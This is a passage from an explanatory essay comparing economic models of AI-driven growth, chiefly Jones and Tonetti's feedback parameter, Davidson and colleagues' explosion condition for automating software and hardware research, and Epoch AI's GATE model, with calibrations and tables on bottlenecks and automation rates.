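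The other simulation applies the computer sector's 9.5-point gap to the whole economy. Growth starts at 4.2% a year, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Growth is faster in the May slides' version, reaching 13% by 2040.

The fast simulation starts in 2020, but the US economy has not grown by 4.2% per person each year since then, so the simulation's dates need care. If the whole economy began to follow the computer sector in 2026, the explosion would come about six years later than in the simulation. The simulation also uses only the gap from the computer sector, not the sector's overall TFP growth of 12.8% a year.

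### The strength of the feedback

Jones and Tonetti summarise the feedback in one number, Φ. When total output rises by 1%, research spending rises by 1% too, and output per person eventually rises by Φ% as a result. If Φ is below 1, each round of feedback is smaller than the last and growth settles at a steady rate. If Φ is above 1, each round is larger and growth explodes. In the baseline case:

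Φ = r × [h + m × s/(1−s)]

Here r is the returns to research, and s is capital's long-run share of income. A 1% increase in ideas improves people by h% and machines by m%. The ratio s/(1−s) includes the effect of higher output on investment in machines. With r at one third, h at 0.5, m at 4.13 and s just over 36%, Φ is 0.95. In the computer-sector simulation, m is 9.96, which makes Φ 2.06.

When Φ is below 1, long-run growth per person is Φn/(1−Φ), where n is population growth. If n is 1% and Φ is 0.95, that rate is 19% a year, but the economy approaches it so slowly that growth is still below 3% a year after 50 years. With a constant population, growth would eventually fall to zero.

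When Φ is above 1, a simplified equation predicts an explosion after 1/((Φ−1)g) years, where g is the initial growth rate. This gives 23 years for the computer-sector simulation, but the explosion takes nearly 40 years in the full simulation because people still do some of the tasks until then.

A Φ of 0.95 is so close to 1 that small changes to the inputs reverse the long-run result. If capital's share settled at its 2023 level of 42%, Φ would be about 1.16. Lowering β from 3 to 2.8 would also push it past 1. Jones and Tonetti give a shortcut that shows how σ and the automation rate matter:

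Φ ≈ [growth in people's productivity + automation rate/(1−σ)] ÷ growth of total output

With people improving by 0.5% a year, an automation rate of 1.7% and total output growing by 3%, this gives 0.98, close to the full formula's value. At σ = 0.5, it gives 1.3, so growth explodes even if automation continues at its historical pace. Halving the automation rate gives 0.57 and long-run growth of 1.3% a year, below today's rate. If people improve by 1.1% a year, the highest rate consistent with the revised accounts, long-run growth is 3.4%.

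The forecast for the next few decades is much more robust than the long-run result. With a Φ of 1.3 and growth starting at 2%, the explosion is still about 170 years away in the simplified equation. It would happen within a few decades only if machines took over tasks much faster than they have in the past.

### Whether research uses the same tasks

The model assumes that a dollar of research spending pays for the same mix of tasks as a dollar of GDP. But GDP includes haircuts, nursing and construction, while research involves much more reading, analysis and planning. In his talk on AI and research, Benjamin Jones separates AI's effects on ordinary production, such as making shoes and cars, from its effects on research tasks. The cost-share formula shows how much this distinction could matter. The table gives the multiple by which research speeds up when AI makes part of the work unlimited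 and all other research inputs stay fixed.

| Share of research costs that AI makes unlimited | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third, as in the economy | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| Two thirds | 1.6 | 3 | 9 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 10 | 100 |

With σ at 0.3, research speeds up by less than a factor of three even when AI does 90% of it. The much larger speed-ups that Davidson assumed also require a higher σ for research. Jones and Tonetti take their σ from evidence on capital and labour in the wider economy, and there are no good estimates for research.

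Research has bottlenecks of its own. Charles Jones points out that computers can invert matrices extremely fast, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. AI systems may learn to make those choices, which would leave equipment as the remaining bottleneck. Assuming that research shares the economy's bottlenecks may be a reasonable approximation for drug trials, crop research or new building methods, where progress depends on physical tests.

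The assumption works least well for AI research. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) notes that the model has a single stock of ideas, so it cannot represent AI research that improves AI directly. In the model, better algorithms lead to more research only by first making the whole economy more productive. The model also gives all ideas an r of one third, while Davidson's estimates were 1.25 for software and about 5 for hardware. With a separate stock of AI ideas, AI could improve quickly while GDP was still growing slowly.

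Recent evidence fits a separate loop better. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but GDP growth had not risen. AI companies' spending had also grown much faster than GDP, which the model rules out for research as a whole because it fixes research's share of output. Research is only about 3% of the economy, so raising its share to 6% would double research input, a bigger increase than the 18% from unlimited cognitive labour. Trammell's *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* notes that research's share of GDP has risen over the past century. The share could keep rising for decades, though not forever.

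Trammell also describes a rival theory of growth in which extra research would do less than Jones and Tonetti assume. In that theory, a larger economy develops more products and spreads its researchers across them, so each product improves at the same rate as before. An economy that was 18% larger would have a wider range of products but the same growth rate. In one version, no product can improve faster than a maximum rate, however many researchers work on it. Growth would keep rising after full automation in that version, because robots could build more robots at an increasing rate, but output would never reach infinity at a finite date. Trammell's best guess is that the difficulty of finding new ideas explains most but not all of the long decline in research productivity.

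### The pace of automation

Critics also object to using the past to predict how quickly AI will take over tasks. Coey considers the historical accounting reasonable but argues that the last three to five years of AI progress should change expectations about the future. AI might also help scientists combine earlier work and choose better experiments, which would change λ and β. In the model, new ideas improve machines by the same percentage at every task, but companies have strong incentives to direct research at the tasks that hold back production.

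The historical data already reflect some of that directed research, since firms have always had reasons to automate expensive work. The accounts cannot show whether AI will make the search for such improvements more effective.

Coey wrote on 11 March 2026, in response to an earlier draft that forecast output only 4% higher by 2040. Charles Jones's February slides contain one simulation, while the 29 March draft has two. The computer-sector simulation partly addresses the objection, because it allows a sharp break with the past. But it keeps the single stock of ideas and the same research equation, so it does not address the objection about AI improving itself. Jones and Tonetti describe their two simulations as extremes and expect the real transition to fall between them.

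Bayesian Investor thinks even the faster one is too slow, and expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. The disagreement is mainly about robots. The blogger expects robots to do general physical work as well as a typical person by around 2030, and argues that AI systems now transfer what they learn between tasks, which earlier machines could not do. The data behind the historical trend end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show this change.

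In the model, the forecast growth of 30% requires machines to take over between a fifth and a quarter of the remaining human tasks every year, assuming that capital's share of income stays roughly constant and people improve by 0.5% a year. Historically, machines have taken over an average of 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year, and only about 4% even in computers. A general-purpose robot could make such a jump possible by automating many tasks at once.

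Bayesian Investor adds that σ between human and automated tasks stops mattering once people are no longer the bottleneck. This fits the model's full-automation case, where output depends only on machines. But the model has no land, energy or raw materials that could become the next bottleneck, so it probably overstates growth after that point. Bayesian Investor expects limits such as energy to remain after 2030.

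Jones responds to forecasts of rapid automation mostly with historical evidence. In his May slides, he notes that more than 20 years have passed since self-driving cars completed a race organised by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in 2005. Electricity and computers each took about 50 years to change the economy, and growth in US income per person has stayed close to 2% a year for 150 years. He suggests that these inventions may have kept growth from slowing. This history is good evidence that a single technology can take decades to spread, but it includes no machine that could learn most human jobs.

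Critics also question the fixed list of tasks, since an economy with powerful AI might create new kinds of work. Jones and Tonetti reply that most apparently new tasks are new ways of doing old ones. Farmers have always had to till the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a tractor guided by GPS. Jones and Tonetti also tried a version of the model in which new products require new tasks, and report that many of its predictions were the same. When σ is below 1, an additional essential task can reduce output, because it gives the economy one more potential bottleneck.

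## A model in which automation outruns the bottlenecks

Jones and Tonetti's single stock of ideas ties AI research to the pace of the whole economy. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) instead give software, hardware and general technology separate stocks, which grow at different rates and feed one another. The team includes Tom Davidson, who built the Full Takeoff Model, and the economist Anton Korinek. They calculate that growth would become explosive once AI did 13% of the work in every sector. That figure comes from a version of the model without bottlenecks, so they also calculate how fast automation must advance to overcome bottlenecks.

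### The explosion condition

The model has four sectors. One produces goods and services, and the others do research on software, on hardware and on general technology. AI labour works alongside people in all four. If the economy spends a constant share of output on chips, the long-run growth rate of AI labour is:

g_C = g_S + g_H + g_Y

Here g_S is the growth rate of software efficiency, g_H that of computation per dollar, and g_Y that of output. Let f be the share of workers' tasks in a sector that AI does. With σ between tasks equal to 1, a 1% increase in AI labour always raises the sector's labour input by f%. Whether growth feeds on itself depends on how much further AI labour that 1% eventually creates:

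- In production, labour input rises by f_Y%. Output rises by less at first, but a richer economy also builds more machines, so output and chip purchases eventually rise by f_Y% too.
- In software research, labour input rises by f_S%, and software eventually becomes f_S·r_S% more efficient.
- In hardware research, chips eventually become f_H·r_H% better.
- In general research, technology improves by f_A·r_A%. The extra output again pays for more machines, which raises the effect on output and chip purchases to f_A·r_A/(1−α)%, where α is capital's share of income.

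Growth is explosive if these four effects add up to more than the original 1%:

f_Y + f_S·r_S + f_H·r_H + f_A·r_A/(1−α) > 1

The sum plays the same role as Φ in Jones and Tonetti's model.

Davidson and colleagues set r to about 1 for software, 5 for hardware and 0.32 for general research. With labour receiving two thirds of income, the last term is 0.48 times f_A. If AI does 10% of the tasks in every sector, the four terms are 0.10, 0.10, 0.50 and 0.05, and add up to 0.75. A 1% increase in AI labour then leads to a further 0.75%, then 0.56%, and so on, for a total of 4%. If AI does 15% of the tasks, the sum is 1.12 and growth explodes.

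The sum reaches 1 when AI does 13% of tasks in all four sectors. If AI automates only software and hardware research, the threshold is 17%. It is 20% for hardware research alone and about 100% for software research alone. Hardware research matters most because its returns are so high: automating one more per cent of its tasks adds five times as much to the sum as automating one more per cent of production. (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column about the paper, put this at about ten times, which does not match an r of 5.)

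Growth also speeds up before the threshold. According to the column, automating 8% of tasks everywhere would double the economy's long-run growth rate, and the equations above give a similar figure of 7%. Under those equations, long-run growth would be 3.6 times as fast with 10% of tasks automated and 8.6 times as fast with 12%. But an economy just past the threshold could take many decades to reach the point where the equations give infinite output.

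### Weaknesses in the calibration

The model's values for the returns to research come from estimates by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020), who studied chips and the US economy, and by Anson Ho and colleagues (2024), who studied language-model algorithms. A large error in the value for general research would not change the thresholds much, but errors in the values for chips and algorithms would matter more.

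An r of 1 puts software exactly on the borderline, and the evidence for it is thin. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* notes that frequent measurements of software research over time are rare. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) lists several further problems:

- The estimates measure how much less computation it takes to *train* a model of a given ability. The supply of AI workers depends on how much computation it takes to *run* one, and returns to research on that may differ.
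- Computing power grew very quickly during the years that the data cover. Some of the progress that researchers attribute to better algorithms may have come from larger experiments, so r would be lower if computing power grew slowly.
- Researchers have only rough measures of how much labour went into the work, which could bias r in either direction.

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* tries to correct for the second problem by giving computing power two thirds of the weight in software research. This cuts the returns to labour to about a third. With the paper's growth rates, r falls from 0.96 for all research inputs together to 0.32 for labour alone. The full cut applies only while computing power stays fixed. In the innovation-network model, better hardware and higher output also increase computing power, which would offset part of the cut.

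The r of 5 for hardware also includes the contribution of laboratories and equipment, and the explosion condition has no term for either. The table shows how the thresholds would change if labour accounted for only a third of the returns to software research, half of those to hardware research, or both.

| Where AI automates tasks | Original values | Software r of 0.32 | Hardware r of 2.5 | Both changes |
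|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four sectors | 13% | 15% | 20% | 23% |
| Software and hardware research | 17% | 19% | 29% | 35% |
| Hardware research only | 20% | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| Software research only | 100% | Impossible | 100% | Impossible |

The threshold for the whole economy stays low even if the returns to software research are much smaller, because most of the sum comes from hardware. But an explosion in software alone depends entirely on r being at least 1.

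### A singularity in six years

Davidson and colleagues also simulate an economy in which AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks everywhere else. Starting from recent trends in AI progress, they find that output reaches infinity within six years.

The explosion condition helps to explain this result. Full automation of software research contributes 1.00, which alone is on the borderline. The other sectors add 0.32, of which hardware research provides 0.25, so a small amount of automation outside software raises the sum well above 1. The explosion arrives quickly because AI labour is already growing fast. At recent rates, the supply of AI computing power grows about 3.3-fold a year and the efficiency of training algorithms about threefold. If the efficiency of running AI improved as quickly as that of training it, and all the extra computing power went to AI workers, their number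 would grow about tenfold a year.

Davidson and colleagues call the six-year figure an illustrative, back-of-the-envelope calculation. It ignores the physical limits on chips and assumes that σ is 1.

With σ at 1, output and research have no ceiling. A millionfold increase in AI labour on 13% of tasks raises labour input sixfold, and another millionfold increase would do the same again. With σ at 0.5, and people staying in their current tasks, even unlimited AI labour on the same 13% of tasks would raise labour input by only 15%. The low thresholds therefore depend on setting σ at 1, an assumption that Jones and Tonetti reject.

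### How fast automation has to advance

When σ is below 1, adding AI labour to a fixed set of tasks has less and less effect, and the terms in the explosion condition shrink. Automating more tasks counteracts this, because each newly automated task adds a use for AI labour and lets people concentrate on the tasks that remain.

To compare the two forces, suppose AI labour C spreads evenly over the automated tasks and human labour L over the rest. In a CES function, the influence of AI labour relative to human labour is:

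ε/(1−ε) = [f/(1−f)]^(1/σ) × (C/L)^(−(1−σ)/σ)

ε is the percentage by which a sector's labour input rises when AI labour rises by 1%. It replaces f in the explosion condition. When σ is 1, ε equals f regardless of the amount of AI labour. When σ is below 1, the second factor falls as AI labour grows, so f/(1−f) has to rise to compensate. Davidson and colleagues therefore require the ratio of unautomated to automated tasks to shrink at least (1−σ) times as fast as AI labour per worker grows.

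For example, suppose σ is 0.5. If AI labour per worker grows at a continuously compounded rate of 100% a year, the ratio has to shrink at a continuously compounded rate of 50% a year, so it has to halve about every 1.4 years. If AI labour per worker grows tenfold a year, the ratio has to halve about every seven months.

The next table starts from an economy in which AI does 13% of tasks and does as much work on each of them as people do on each of theirs. It shows the share of tasks that AI must do later to keep the same influence.

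| σ | After AI labour per worker grows 10-fold | After 1,000-fold | After a millionfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 43% | 95% | 99.96% |
| 0.5 | 32% | 83% | 99.3% |
| 0.67 | 24% | 60% | 94% |
| 0.8 | 19% | 37% | 70% |
| 1 | 13% | 13% | 13% |

With bottlenecks, 13% is only a starting point. Explosive growth makes AI labour grow at an increasing rate, so automation has to accelerate too, and every task has to be automated by the time the equations reach infinity. The requirement is slightly less strict in practice, because automating a task also brings its own gain when AI can do much more of it than people did.

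This is why the paper and Jones and Tonetti's model can produce such different forecasts from the same account of how bottlenecks work. In the column, Davidson and colleagues describe bottlenecks as "an important feature of the economics of AI" and their result as a "statement about possibility". They calculate how fast automation must proceed for an explosion to occur, but do not predict whether AI will reach that speed.

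### Whether automation is fast enough

Automation would have to proceed far faster than it has in the past to keep up with rapid growth in AI labour. Jones and Tonetti's estimates for US private business imply that the ratio of unautomated to automated tasks fell from 2.0 in 1950 to 0.23 in 2023, or about 3% a year. At σ = 0.5, that pace can keep up with 6% annual growth in the work machines do per worker, but not with AI labour that grows tenfold a year.

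AI may automate tasks much faster than earlier machines did, but few measurements of this exist. One possible starting point is October 2026, when roughly 12% of Google DeepMind's code changes needed no human help. If AI labour grew tenfold a year and σ were 0.5, that share would have to reach about 30% after one year, 58% after two and 81% after three. A single figure is not enough to tell whether the share is rising that fast. Code changes also vary greatly in the work they involve, and writing code is only part of research.

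Income shares provide another test. In competitive markets, ε is AI's share of a sector's spending on human and AI labour, so automation is keeping pace as long as that share does not fall. By a similar test, automation by computers has not kept pace since 2000, because computers' share of income has fallen. AI's share of the economy is rising, which suggests that the range of work it does is expanding fast enough for now, but the share is still so small that early adoption could explain the rise. The equivalent test for research would use the share of laboratories' labour costs that goes to running AI systems, which AI companies do not publish.

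Cunningham and colleagues tried to test the software loop more directly, using their own version of the condition. They calculated that progress at Anthropic would sustain its own acceleration if replacing Claude Opus 4.7 with Opus 4.8 made research 15% more productive. From the previous two years of AI progress, they estimated that the real gain was smaller, but they describe their calibration as very rough, and it covers only software. In the innovation-network model, hardware research could still bring the total above 1.

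### Research and output at different speeds

Each sector has its own tasks and could have its own σ, so automation may keep pace in one and fall behind in another.

If automation keeps pace only in software and hardware research, the explosion condition reduces to the two middle terms, and the threshold is 17% with the original values. AI capability could then accelerate while GDP stayed near its ceiling, a combination Davidson assumed in 2023.

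GDP could still rise if AI also kept its influence in general research. If ε there stayed at 20%, each tenfold increase in AI labour would eventually improve general technology by 16% and, once the economy had built more machines, raise output by 25%. This would hold even if AI labour had become useless for production itself. However, keeping ε at 20% would require AI or robots to take over more and more of the field trials, clinical work and laboratory tests.

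If automation keeps pace only in production, the sum cannot exceed 1, and it reaches 1 only when AI does all the production work. People would still be improving technology then, so growth would keep rising, but output would not become infinite in finite time.

Automation is probably most likely to keep up in software research, because the work takes place on computers, AI companies can deploy a new model internally at once, and substitution between tasks may be easier than in the rest of the economy. If σ were 0.8 in software research and 0.5 in production, tenfold yearly growth in AI labour would require the ratio of unautomated to automated tasks to halve every 18 months in research and every seven months in production. But software research has an r of only about 1, so keeping pace there is not enough without help from hardware.

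### Tasks that AI can never do

If some tasks always need people, the ratio of unautomated to automated tasks cannot fall below a certain level. If σ is also below 1, AI labour eventually outgrows this ratio, ε falls towards zero, and growth stops being explosive.

The feedback can continue for a long time before that. Suppose AI does 99% of the tasks in software research, a fixed number of people do the other 1%, and σ is 0.5. As before, AI and people start out doing the same amount of work per task.

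| AI labour, as a multiple of its starting level | Rise in research input from 1% more AI labour | Research input, as a multiple of its starting level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99% | 1 |
| 10 | 0.91% | 9.2 |
| 100 | 0.50% | 50 |
| 1,000 | 0.09% | 91 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 100 |

The software term in the explosion condition is close to 1 at first and still 0.91 after a tenfold increase in AI labour. By the time it has halved, research input has risen 50-fold. If people always did 5% of the tasks, research input could still rise 20-fold. A few permanently human tasks therefore matter a great deal for the eventual outcome, but much less for whether AI research speeds up over the next few years.

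Full automation does not remove every bottleneck either. The model leaves out the limits on dividing and coordinating research that Trammell describes. He expects the switch from people to AI to make coordination easier, because copies of an AI system can start with the same knowledge and share their experiment logs without any training. But copies of one system tend to make the same mistakes. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. AI companies could eventually build more varied teams, but past estimates of r do not indicate how quickly.

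### Bottlenecks in GATE

Davidson and colleagues take the extent of automation as given. Epoch AI's *GATE* calculates it from computing power, as the Full Takeoff Model does. The share of tasks that AI can do rises by the same amount each time effective compute increases tenfold, until AI can do them all.

This rule can produce automation fast enough to overcome a moderate bottleneck. GATE sets ρ between labour tasks to −0.65, so σ is about 0.61. Suppose AI starts with 20% of tasks and reaches 100% after a ten-thousandfold increase in effective compute, as in Davidson's 2023 estimate, and AI labour grows in proportion to that compute. After a hundredfold increase, AI does 60% of tasks, and the ratio of unautomated to automated tasks has fallen sixfold. At σ = 0.61, the ratio needs to fall 6.1-fold to offset the growth in AI labour, so automation almost exactly keeps pace. At σ = 0.5, the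 ratio would need to fall tenfold, and AI labour would lose influence until automation was nearly complete. GATE's own assumptions make keeping pace harder, because the last tasks to be automated need a billion times as much computation per worker as the first.

GATE limits production and research differently. In production, the tasks left to people hold back output, but capital does not impose a ceiling, because σ between capital and labour is 1. The model does not divide research into tasks. Instead, progress in hardware and software depends on spending, and the model caps how good each technology can become. By default, chips can become 100,000 times as good as at the start. For software, the documentation gives both 10,000 and 100,000 times. Growth slows steadily as a technology approaches its limit, so when chips are about 300 times as good, halfway on a logarithmic scale, the same conditions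 produce half as much growth as at the start.

GATE has no formal ceiling on the pace of research, but more spending hardly raises the pace. The model sets λ for research spending at 0.14, so spending a hundred times as much makes progress only 1.9 times as fast, and a tenfold speed-up would take about 14 million times the spending. The value of 0.14 combines an estimate of 0.4 for the effect of labour, based mainly on the chess program Stockfish, with an assumption that research labour rises much more slowly than spending. Potlogea and Ho (2025) explain in *AI and explosive growth redux* that rapid self-improvement in software would require the whole economy in GATE to grow by more than 1,000% a year. The model therefore cannot represent a case in which AI research accelerates well before GDP does.

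Output nevertheless grows very fast in GATE's simulations. With the default settings, growth can exceed 20% a year once AI has automated 30% of tasks, and it reaches 30% a year once AI has automated 50–70%. The bottleneck still applies, because with σ at 0.61 and workers free to change tasks, even unlimited AI labour on 30% of tasks would raise total labour input only about 2.5-fold. Growth of 20% a year would use up that gain in about five years, so that pace lasts only if automation continues.

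Potlogea and Ho also ran a version in which companies capture only part of the benefit of their research, investors doubt that full automation is possible, and displaced workers never find other tasks. Growth was still 12% a year when AI had automated 40% of tasks. They conclude that bottlenecks between tasks restrain growth less than sceptics think. However, GATE leaves out general research, which could raise growth further. It also does not model robots separately, and the need for robots could slow the automation of physical work.

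The timing of the results is less credible. In the default simulation, the world economy grew by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely. GATE assumes that a single planner chooses all investment to maximise the long-run value of consumption. This planner would have spent $25 trillion on AI in 2025, about 24% of world output, whereas major AI companies actually spent around $200 billion in 2024, according to the model's documentation. Adding investors' doubts and the benefits of research that its funders don't capture to the model lowers the planner's spending only to about 15% of world output, and Potlogea and Ho could not explain the rest of the gap.
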